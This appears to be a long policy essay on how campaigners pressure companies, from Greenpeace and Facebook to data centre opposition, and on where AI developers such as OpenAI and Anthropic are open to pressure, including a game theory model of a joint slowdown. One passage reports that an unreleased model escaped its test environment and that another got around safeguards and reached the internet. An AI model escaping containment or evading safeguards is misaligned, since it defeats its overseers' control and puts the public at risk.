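In April 2011 Greenpeace also ranked Facebook against other companies in "How Dirty Is Your Data?", which put Facebook's reliance on coal at 53.2 per cent. Greenpeace gave Facebook an F for where it built its data centres and Ds for transparency and its efforts to reduce emissions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook “Friends” Renewable Energy* (2011). It praised Verizon and Dell for choosing sites with hydroelectric power, which made it harder for Facebook to argue that it had no alternative.

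Greenpeace ended the campaign on 15 December 2011, when it had 700,000 online supporters. Facebook had agreed to prefer sites with access to clean energy and to encourage utilities to produce more of it. Eco-Business' *Greenpeace declares victory over Facebook data centers* noted that the agreement had few measurable goals and included projects that Facebook had already started. The most substantial concession was on the choice of sites, for which Facebook had received its F, so the ranking may have influenced that concession. But Greenpeace had asked Facebook to stop using coal by a set year, and it accepted a preference for sites with access to clean energy instead.

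A company can easily override such a preference. The Verge reported that Meta (formerly Facebook) was building a huge gas-powered data centre in Louisiana, which didn't contradict the campaign's slogan because the slogan was about coal.

### Home Depot's suppliers

Home Depot was one of the secondary targets in the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) campaign against old-growth logging. In *RAN30*, RAN's own history, Herrera puts the retailer's share of the world lumber market at close to 10 per cent. RAN and other groups organised protests at Home Depot stores in October 1998, after the company had broken one promise to them.

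Activists picketed 150 stores, sometimes abseiling from the roofs or chaining themselves to piles of old-growth wood, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling*. Others took over the stores' intercoms. In May 1999 a shareholder proposal to phase out old-growth wood won 11 per cent of the vote. Three months later, Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised to stop selling wood from "endangered areas" by the end of 2002 and to favour wood certified as sustainable. Lowe's and IKEA made similar commitments within a year.

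Home Depot cut its purchases of Indonesian lauan, a tropical hardwood, by 70 per cent, and bought its redwood from two companies committed to sustainable forestry. According to the timber trade magazine TTJ, RAN called this "impressive" but said the company had failed to lead the market away from old-growth wood. Home Depot had no plans to stop importing lauan altogether.

Home Depot's promise set a clear deadline but did not make clear which forests it covered. NRDC, an American environmental group, later found that the company was still using much the same wording as in 1999 and had never defined an "endangered" forest. Campaigners could check how much lauan the company bought, but without a definition they could not prove that a particular forest was off limits.

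### Amazon's employees

In December 2018, 28 current and former Amazon employees filed a shareholder proposal asking the company for a plan to deal with climate change. The group that grew out of this effort, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, published an open letter the following April. More than 7,600 employees eventually signed it. Among other things, they wanted Amazon to end its use of fossil fuels and stop helping oil companies find new deposits.

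ISS and Glass Lewis, two large firms that advise investors on how to vote, supported the proposal. Amazon's board opposed it, saying that the company was already doing what the proposal asked, according to HR Dive. The proposal won about 30 per cent of the vote in May 2019, compared with 18.4 per cent for a 2026 Amazon proposal on AI and climate goals.

On 9 September the employees announced a walkout for the 20th. On the 19th, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, launched the Climate Pledge, a promise to reach *net-zero* emissions by 2040, meaning that Amazon would remove or offset any greenhouse gases it still emitted. He also promised that Amazon would use only renewable electricity by 2030, buy 100,000 electric delivery vans and spend $100 million on reforestation. Scientific American's *Amazon Workers Win Climate Dispute, But It Is “Not Enough”* reported that the employees called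 it "a big win, but not enough". Up to 2,000 of them still walked out.

Amazon had said in February 2019 that it would publish its carbon footprint, and it now traces its net-zero goal to a planning meeting in 2015. It could hardly have drawn up the whole pledge in ten days. The employees probably made Amazon announce the plan sooner and may have made the plan more ambitious, but they did not get the company to drop its oil customers. Fortune (2020) reported that in January 2020 more than 300 of them criticised Amazon's climate record under their own names, despite a company policy that they said put their jobs at risk.

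Amazon has done best on the parts of the pledge that required specific purchases. It had more than 52,700 electric vans by the end of 2025, and since 2023 it has bought enough renewable energy each year to match its electricity use. But its total emissions rose by 58 per cent between 2019 and 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025*. Buying renewable energy doesn't cancel out the emissions from building data centres or from fuel for deliveries.

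### The banks' net-zero alliance

RAN and the Sierra Club have pressed banks for years to stop financing new fossil fuel projects, partly by working with other groups to publish an annual report on the banks' lending. Many banks instead promised to cut the emissions from their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. In 2021 the United Nations helped set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance to coordinate these promises, and the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak. Campaigners deserve only part of the credit, because the UN was also recruiting banks.

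Banks began leaving the UN-backed climate alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election promising more oil and gas production, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. American banks left first, followed by Canadian ones. The remaining members voted to close the alliance in October 2025. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its work earlier that year, soon after its largest member, BlackRock, left.

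A bank could leave the alliance and keep its own climate targets. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reported that Wells Fargo had dropped its 2030 and 2050 targets, while the other five major American banks had kept theirs. The Sierra Club considered those targets too weak, and banks were still funding new fossil fuel projects.

Luders's two costs help explain the collapse, because they can change after a company concedes. In 2021 joining the alliance committed a bank to little in the short term and earned it praise. By 2025 membership could bring legal trouble and anger the party in power, while campaigners were no more able to punish a bank for leaving than before. Banks also tend to follow one another, which had helped the alliance grow but also made departures spread.

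### Climate goals and the AI boom

The pressure on technology companies' climate goals was commercial rather than political. Google, Microsoft and Amazon set their goals before the AI boom and have officially kept them, but their emissions are rising. The figures in the table come from GeekWire, Tom's Hardware, Transport Topics and ESG Dive.

| Company | Main goal | Emissions in 2025 compared with 2024 | Compared with the base year |
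|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030, including halving its 2019 emissions | Up 18% | Up 81% since 2019 |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Up 25% | Up nearly 58% since 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Up 16% | Up 58% since 2019 |

Google now emits 81 per cent more than it did in 2019 and has to get down to half its 2019 emissions, a cut of 72 per cent in five years. Its electricity use rose by 37 per cent in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

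Microsoft's emissions increase looks worse partly because it stopped buying a type of renewable energy certificate that lowers reported emissions without necessarily adding any clean power. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* reported that electricity rose from 2 to 13 per cent of the company's footprint. That rise accounts for roughly 2.3 million of the 4.1 million tonnes Microsoft added. Even if the accounting change caused the entire rise in electricity emissions, growth in Microsoft's other emissions would still have raised its total by about 11 per cent.

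Google estimates that its footprint would have been five times larger without its climate programme, and Microsoft estimates that it would have emitted 34 million tonnes without its own, instead of 20 million. These are the companies' own estimates, but both have signed large contracts for clean power, so their climate goals have probably had some effect.

The companies' emissions goals are weak because they cover total emissions, and growth can add emissions faster than a company cuts them. Google would have to build data centres more slowly to be sure of meeting its goal, which could mean falling behind in AI. Nobody can force it to do so, and the deadline is far enough away for Google to say it can still meet the goal. Microsoft says it remains committed to its 2030 goal, yet in June 2026 it agreed to take power for 20 years from a new gas plant in Texas. Google's promise not to build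 AI weapons was also unenforceable, so the company was free to drop it when the market changed.

### Data centres and their neighbours

Most people who oppose data centres have more immediate concerns than net zero, such as electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. Many simply want the company to build somewhere else.

Microsoft wanted to build a data center on 244 acres in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and needed the village board to rezone the land. Hundreds of residents objected. In October 2025, days before the board was due to vote, Microsoft withdrew, citing "community feedback", according to TMJ4's *Microsoft pulls plug on plans for 244-acre data center in Caledonia*. The company said it would look for another site in the area.

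Three months later, Microsoft made promises to communities across the United States in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of powering its data centres, including new grid equipment, and called it "politically unrealistic" to expect the public to pay. Microsoft also promised to use 40 per cent less water for a given amount of computing by 2030, to return more water to each local district than it takes out, and to publish its water use by region.

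Local opposition was one cause of these promises. Another was Donald Trump's demand that technology companies "pay their own way", which Latitude Media reported. Bloomberg described the electricity promise as an attempt to head off customers' anger and said it was unclear how Microsoft would keep it.

Microsoft's water promise allows its total use to rise. If the company doubled its computing and used 40 per cent less water per unit of computing, its total use would rise by 20 per cent. In July 2026 it reported that it had replenished more water worldwide than it had withdrawn, but there can still be a shortage in one district. It also published water and electricity figures for individual sites for the first time, so residents can check how much their local site uses.

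Amazon says it already pays the full electricity costs of its data centres, and it aims to return more water than they use by 2030. In October 2026 it abandoned plans for four data centres in Northern Virginia after a local backlash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. Ehsan (2026) valued the project at $427 million in *Amazon Just Walked Away From a $427 Million Data Center Plan*.

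Local opposition is not always the only reason a developer withdraws a project. When Diode Ventures dropped a data centre in rural East Texas in July 2026, it blamed the governor's tougher stance on such projects, according to *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (Huff, 2026). Local opposition may also have influenced the governor.

### xAI's turbines

xAI made no comparable concession. To power its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, it installed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 over 27 of them. It wants the court to stop xAI from running turbines without permits, make it install the best available pollution controls and fine it for each day of violations, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.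 Earthjustice is one of the legal groups representing the NAACP.

xAI said it had relied on Mississippi's environmental regulator, which considered the turbines mobile and temporary because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. It kept expanding. By July regulators had counted 69 turbines, which could generate about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

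In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that cutting off the data centre's power would threaten national security. The court refused on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal, ruling that the turbines did not count as mobile and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Neither ruling shut down any turbines, but the case can now proceed.

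The fines alone might not stop xAI. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the total would be

27 × $124,426 × 365 = $1.2 billion.

The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts from those turbines could support about $5 billion to $6 billion in annual revenue. Some of that power goes to cooling, and revenue isn't profit, but xAI might still prefer to pay the fine. An order to shut down the turbines would hurt the company much more.

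### Why a building site gives opponents leverage

A company usually needs land, electricity and several permits before it can open a data centre. Local officials control some of these and answer to the people who live nearby. Opponents therefore know who will decide, where, and often on what date. In Caledonia, opponents only needed to convince Microsoft that it might lose one vote on a village board.

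Cleanview estimates that a 500-megawatt data centre could lose about $15 million in revenue for each day that it opens late. Paying more for electricity or moving to a more welcoming town may cost far less than a delay.

Releasing a model requires no such permission, even under California's SB 53. A developer can release one from any office whenever it chooses, and the people the model might harm live all over the world and may not know they are at risk. By contrast, someone who lives half a mile from a gas turbine can hear it, measure the pollution and show a court how it affects them.

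Local opponents have the most leverage before a company builds. xAI got its turbines running first, so its opponents had to ask a judge to switch off a working power plant. Even a successful campaign may only move the data centre to another town, as Microsoft hoped to do in Wisconsin. Local demands also rarely concern what the company does with its computers, so a developer could pay for all its electricity, replace all the water it uses, build a wall against the noise and still train the same model.

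## Where AI developers are vulnerable to pressure and where they are not

A supermarket that switches to cage-free eggs pays about 19 cents more per dozen and keeps selling everything else as before. If it refuses, campaigners can embarrass it in front of shoppers who could switch to another supermarket nearby. In Luders's terms, the supermarket has a low concession cost and a fairly high disruption cost.

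How much a frontier developer would lose by agreeing to a campaign's demand depends heavily on the demand. It would lose almost nothing by publishing a whistleblowing policy, but if it trained its models more slowly, it could lose the lead that its sales depend on. The harm a campaign can do to it also varies, because those who can hurt it most, such as large customers and state officials, are mostly not campaigners.

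| Source of leverage | What the cases showed | How strong it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce staff | Staff helped to end Google's Maven contract, but OpenAI still fired three safety researchers. | Strong if many threaten to leave, weak for a few |
| Consumers | QuitGPT probably cost OpenAI under 1% of its revenue, but the bad publicity helped to change a contract. | Weak on revenue, moderate on publicity |
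| Business customers | The Pentagon pressed Anthropic through its customers, and Anthropic kept its limits anyway. | Potentially strong, but campaigners have barely used it |
| Investors | Every AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026 failed, while SoftBank's funding terms pushed OpenAI to restructure. | Weak through votes, strong through funding terms |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | No case tested whether suppliers would press a developer over safety. | Strong in principle, but suppliers have little motive |
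| Insurers | No case tested this. | Weak for now |
| Attorneys general | Two of them got OpenAI to accept enforceable conditions. | The strongest so far, where a law fits the complaint |
| Reputation with lawmakers | Developers promised outside access within days of an alarm in Congress. | Good for quick promises, poor for firm ones |
| Stated missions | OpenAI's charitable purpose gave officials a legal hold, while Anthropic simply rewrote its promise to pause. | Strong only where the mission is legally binding |

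### Business customers

Anthropic earns about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses and has more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026). If 48 customers each paying $1 million a year left, Anthropic would lose about as much revenue as OpenAI would from all of QuitGPT's claimed cancellations.

RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) points out that large customers can delay, renegotiate or abandon their contracts. But PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40 per cent more each year, so campaigners would be asking managers to give up a service they want more of. A smaller request is more likely to succeed. For example, a hospital could agree to renew its contract only after seeing an outside safety assessment, which would be a small burden on the hospital and would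 give the developer a commercial reason to get one.

### Chip and cloud suppliers

Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others. An analyst told Morningstar that this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has, but that it has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more elsewhere if new capacity arrives late. Neighbours who delay a data centre can therefore hurt a developer that doesn't own it.

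One of Anthropic's suppliers is also a competitor. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which took the figure from SpaceX's filing. InterCapital reports that either side can leave the contract with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk could therefore seriously damage Anthropic within a few months by ending the contract, though SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year.

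The other suppliers have just as little reason to use their power for safety. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Home Depot could buy its wood from someone else when the Rainforest Action Network pressed it, but Amazon would risk losing one of its largest customers if it put pressure on Anthropic. Campaigners might still persuade a cloud company to enforce a rule it already has, as Microsoft did with its ban on mass surveillance.

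### Insurers

Insurers could reward safety by charging careful developers less, but many are refusing to cover AI at all. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could leave customers arguing over claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

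Insurers also don't know which precautions work. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell them evidence on this, said that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92 per cent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). If she is right, insurers can't simply reuse the conditions in their cybersecurity policies.

Once an insurer excludes AI claims, it has no financial reason to care whether a model is safe. The businesses that use the model then bear the losses, and they might ask developers to compensate them or show that outsiders have tested the model. But this could take years, and many firms don't yet know they have lost their cover. Campaigners who want insurers' help would do better to ask for cover that depends on outside testing than to encourage more exclusions.

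### Recruits and lawmakers

People who turn down a job can also put pressure on a developer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so his account is hard to check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the method but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. Campaigners could easily copy the method by asking graduates who turn down a lab to tell it why.

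Developers also respond quickly when they fear new laws. On 12 September, less than two months before the midterm elections, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggested that this might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

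In early December, six companies told the White House when they would fulfill promises they had made in September. They agreed to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Campaigners' demands often lack such deadlines. But the promises are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

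### What conceding costs

Publishing a policy involves little expense or risk because the company has usually written it already and competitors can't use it to build a better model. Customers barely notice, and the company can change the policy later. Hiring an auditor costs more, but it doesn't reduce the company's lead unless the auditor can delay a release.

A company that slows down risks losing customers, who can move to whichever company has the best model. It may also find it hard to catch up, because developers now use their best models to build the next ones. The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of AI companies have signed, describes "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

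Companies sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The company delayed training again in September after a model got around safeguards and reached the internet.

Anthropic went further on 30 November and said it had put off *pre-training* its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones.

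These delays show that a developer can tolerate losing some weeks, but not that it would give up a year, and both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts them competitively. Calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist called for one on the day the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person.

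### If both companies slow down

Suppose two developers, Elm and Fir, each choose whether to race or slow down for a year. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, minus the losses each expects from accidents and lawsuits.

| | Fir races | Fir slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Elm races** | Elm 4, Fir 4 | Elm 8, Fir 1 |
| **Elm slows down** | Elm 1, Fir 8 | Elm 6, Fir 6 |

If Fir races, Elm earns $4 billion by racing and $1 billion by slowing down. Its concession cost is $3 billion, so campaigners would have to threaten it with a larger loss. That loss would be more than 60 times what QuitGPT's claimed cancellations would have cost OpenAI in a year.

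Now suppose campaigners ask each company to slow down only if the other does. If both accept, each earns $6 billion instead of $4 billion, so both should agree even without a threat.

But either company could earn more by promising to slow down and secretly racing. Say Elm cheats, Fir discovers it after *m* months, and both then race for the rest of the year. Elm earns

8 × m/12 + 4 × (12 − m)/12 = 4 + m/3 billion dollars.

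Cheating would earn Elm more than the $6 billion it would earn honestly only if *m* is greater than 6. If inspectors would catch Elm within three months, cheating would earn it $5 billion, so it would do better to keep its promise. If Elm cheated anyway, Fir would earn $3.25 billion, so by signing, Fir risks losing $0.75 billion for a chance to gain $2 billion.

The agreement depends on several assumptions:

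- **Each company can check the other.** The checks must also be quick enough to make cheating unprofitable.
- **Both prefer a joint slowdown to a race.** A company that is behind may want to keep racing to catch up.
- **No third developer overtakes them.** Otherwise both could lose their customers to it.
- **They agree on what slowing down means.** A limit on computing power used for training would be easier to check than a promise to be careful.
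- **The law allows it.** Antitrust law may forbid such an agreement even if it would make AI safer.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, and Amodei calls them the key step in making any such promise verifiable. METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but studying one training run at OpenAI wouldn't reveal whether the company was secretly training another model elsewhere.

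AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies' public support for pacing was an illegal agreement to restrain competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

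AI companies may be able to cooperate in some ways without a broad antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) sets out the case that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety agreements. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Campaigners could ask each company for a separate public promise, which might be safer than a pact, but the lawsuit suggests that even public statements carry some risk.

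### Less careful rivals

Campaigns may do the most damage to the most open company. It publishes its incidents and gives outsiders access, so critics have more to use against it, while a secretive competitor escapes attention and gains customers. This is a strong objection to asking one company to slow down alone. In the example, if Elm slows down and Fir does not, Fir's profit doubles from $4 billion to $8 billion.

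The objection is much weaker against demands that are easy to meet, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. A concession by one company can also make it harder for the next to refuse, as when Anthropic promised access for evaluators and Altman matched the promise the same day.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company uses recruits, customers and the press to make others copy it. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence this way, and that this does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei also says that a company can have some of this influence without leading, which weakens his case for staying in front.

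Campaigners can reduce the harm to open companies by making the same demand of every developer in quick succession and by treating secrecy as worse than a disclosed fault. This won't always work on a company as slow to respond to criticism as xAI.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

An *open-weight* developer lets anyone download its trained model. Once the model is released, a boycott can't do much and a court can't recall every copy, so campaigners have to act beforehand. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American attorneys general and members of Congress have little direct power. Campaigners could pressure American app stores and cloud companies that offer Chinese models, but people could still download them elsewhere.

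Chinese developers also have no obvious reason to join a slowdown that American companies proposed. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, concluded that the American executives really wanted to preserve their market dominance. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

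This limits how long a slowdown could last without China. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and cut their pace by half while Chinese developers continue at full speed. After a year, the Americans have made six months' progress, the Chinese have made twelve, and the lead is gone. A longer slowdown would need Chinese cooperation or some way to slow China's developers too, such as tighter controls on chip exports. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller step than letting each side inspect the other's training.

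Most of what campaigners have asked for so far wouldn't reduce American companies' lead over Chinese developers, who gain nothing when Google publishes its test results on time or Meta stops silencing a former employee.

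## How AI companies respond to their critics

Between April and October 2025, in the dispute over its restructuring plan, OpenAI appointed a commission of community leaders, dropped part of the plan, told California's attorney general that its critics were echoing its competitors, sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, and signed a binding agreement with the state.

Companies often mix open and hostile responses, partly because different people handle different critics. A company's researchers may invite an evaluator in while its lawyers write to the evaluator's friends. Classifying each action is therefore more useful than calling a company open or hostile.

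| Response | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The company has neither answered nor changed anything months later. | Meta and xAI had published no full whistleblowing policy eleven months after a campaign asked AI companies for one. |
| Rebut | It disputes the critics' facts or reasoning and does nothing else to them. | Google said it was meeting its Seoul commitments. |
| Concede in words | It could carry on exactly as before without breaking its promise. | AI companies welcomed a petition on pacing that asked governments to act first. |
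| Concede in substance | Outsiders can name something it has started or stopped doing. | OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. |
| Bring critics inside | It gives them a role, access or money. | Anthropic gave METR's staff desks and access to internal tools. |
| Punish | Critics lose something they would have kept by staying quiet. | OpenAI's old exit agreements put the shares of anyone who criticised it at risk. |

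These tests can mislead. A company that seems to ignore a demand may be acting on it privately, as Apple did when it threatened to remove Grok from its store. Punishment is even harder to identify because the company usually has another explanation. Google said the protesters it dismissed had disrupted its offices, and OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired in 2026 had mishandled sensitive information. If a company went much further than its stated reason required, that reason is probably not the full explanation.

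### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. Encode also received a subpoena, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

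The same month, a process server delivered legal papers to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, in Oklahoma. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) listed the other known recipients: the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Ekō.

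OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Malay Mail (2025) reported that OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassing the company, and that a judge ruled in August that he had to face them. OpenAI also says Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign against it. Evidence that he had secretly paid for some of the criticism would have been useful to OpenAI, whose lawyers had already hinted at such a link in their May letter to Bonta.

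Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests sent to Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*.

| Requests | What OpenAI wanted | Limited to Musk or another rival? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding or funding Encode | Yes |
| 2, 3 | Encode's dealings over OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Mostly |
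| 5 | The name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on Musk's involvement in an open letter about the restructuring | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on Musk's offer for OpenAI, or any other bid | Mostly |

Request 7, which concerned SB 53, caused the most anger because the legislature was still debating the bill when the deputy served the subpoena. The Midas Project's subpoena did not mention the bill, but it asked the group to identify all its funders and hand over everything it had on OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

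Kwon defended the subpoenas as a routine way to gather information. Encode had filed an *amicus brief*, a submission from a non-party, supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon wrote that the brief, together with funding that Encode had not fully disclosed, "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

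Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter, accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to ask third parties narrow, well-founded questions about Musk. But he pointed out that Encode's brief already said who had funded it, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in the case. All four groups had campaigned publicly against the restructuring and had also criticised Musk.

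The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI had better grounds for asking the Future of Life Institute about ties to Musk, since he gave it $10 million in 2015.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, but that doesn't explain why it needed a small nonprofit's correspondence about a state safety bill. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would be easier to believe if Kwon had apologised, as he did over the exit agreements in 2024, but he defended the requests twice.

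### What the subpoenas achieved

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He warned that OpenAI could become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but accused the company of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

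The court was also wary of OpenAI's requests for evidence. In August, a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's takeover attempt said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". That month, a magistrate judge ruled that further evidence-gathering on Musk's offer and any part Meta had played in it had to wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The ruling concerned Musk's case and did not decide whether OpenAI had abused its power to subpoena nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, over a month later, though its president had received one personally in August.

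Encode objected and handed over nothing, so OpenAI seems to have learned little from it. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused other requests, and that the time for gathering evidence was over.

Responding was still expensive for such small organisations. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project, which had raised less than $75,000 the year before, tried to buy legal insurance afterwards. Johnston told Field that every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

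The requests also threatened the groups' sources. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and anyone thinking of talking to the Midas Project now had to consider that OpenAI might demand the group's messages. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He thought its approach might be appropriate in a dispute between two huge companies but called it "really oppressive" to use on nonprofits.

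No group known to have received a subpoena is known to have dropped its campaign, and the story brought the groups far more attention than they would otherwise have had. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation wasn't pleased that the attention was going to the subpoenas instead of the restructuring. It is harder to know how many people decided not to start criticising OpenAI. Johnston thought the tactic might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced.

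### Grants, advisers and co-optation

OpenAI was meanwhile courting other nonprofits. It had announced its commission on charitable work on 2 April 2025, a week before the coalition's petition to Bonta. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) noted that the company had to show its nonprofit was still a real philanthropy while arguing that the nonprofit should give up control. The commission held listening sessions with community groups. Johnston complained that OpenAI publicly boasted of these sessions while sending legal demands about an open letter that many of the same groups had signed.

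In July 2025 OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups, equal to about 0.04 per cent of the $130 billion stake that OpenAI's nonprofit received that October. The petitioners had asked for independent control of OpenAI's charitable assets, which the fund did not provide.

AI companies fund research into the dangers of their own products. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Researchers who depend on such grants, or on special access to a company's models, have a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

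Critics often describe the grants and roles that companies give their opponents as *co-optation*, which means winning opponents over with money or status without changing the conduct they objected to. A grant alone doesn't prove co-optation. There should also be evidence that the recipients became less critical, that the money or the role was the reason, and that the company hadn't fixed the problem. One could compare groups that narrowly won a grant with similar groups that narrowly missed one. If only the winners became less critical, the money was probably the cause.

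There are ordinary reasons for all of these arrangements. A charity is supposed to give money away, and a company that consulted no outsiders would deserve more criticism than one that did. Safety research is expensive, and some of it is impossible without access to the company's models. Campaigners themselves often ask for these roles. Not For Private Gain asked for a nonprofit director with relevant expertise, so it would be odd to treat Paul Christiano's appointment as co-optation merely because he accepted. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic while working in its offices. Transluce's decision to accept less access than it had called for looks more like co-optation, but it could have been a sensible compromise.

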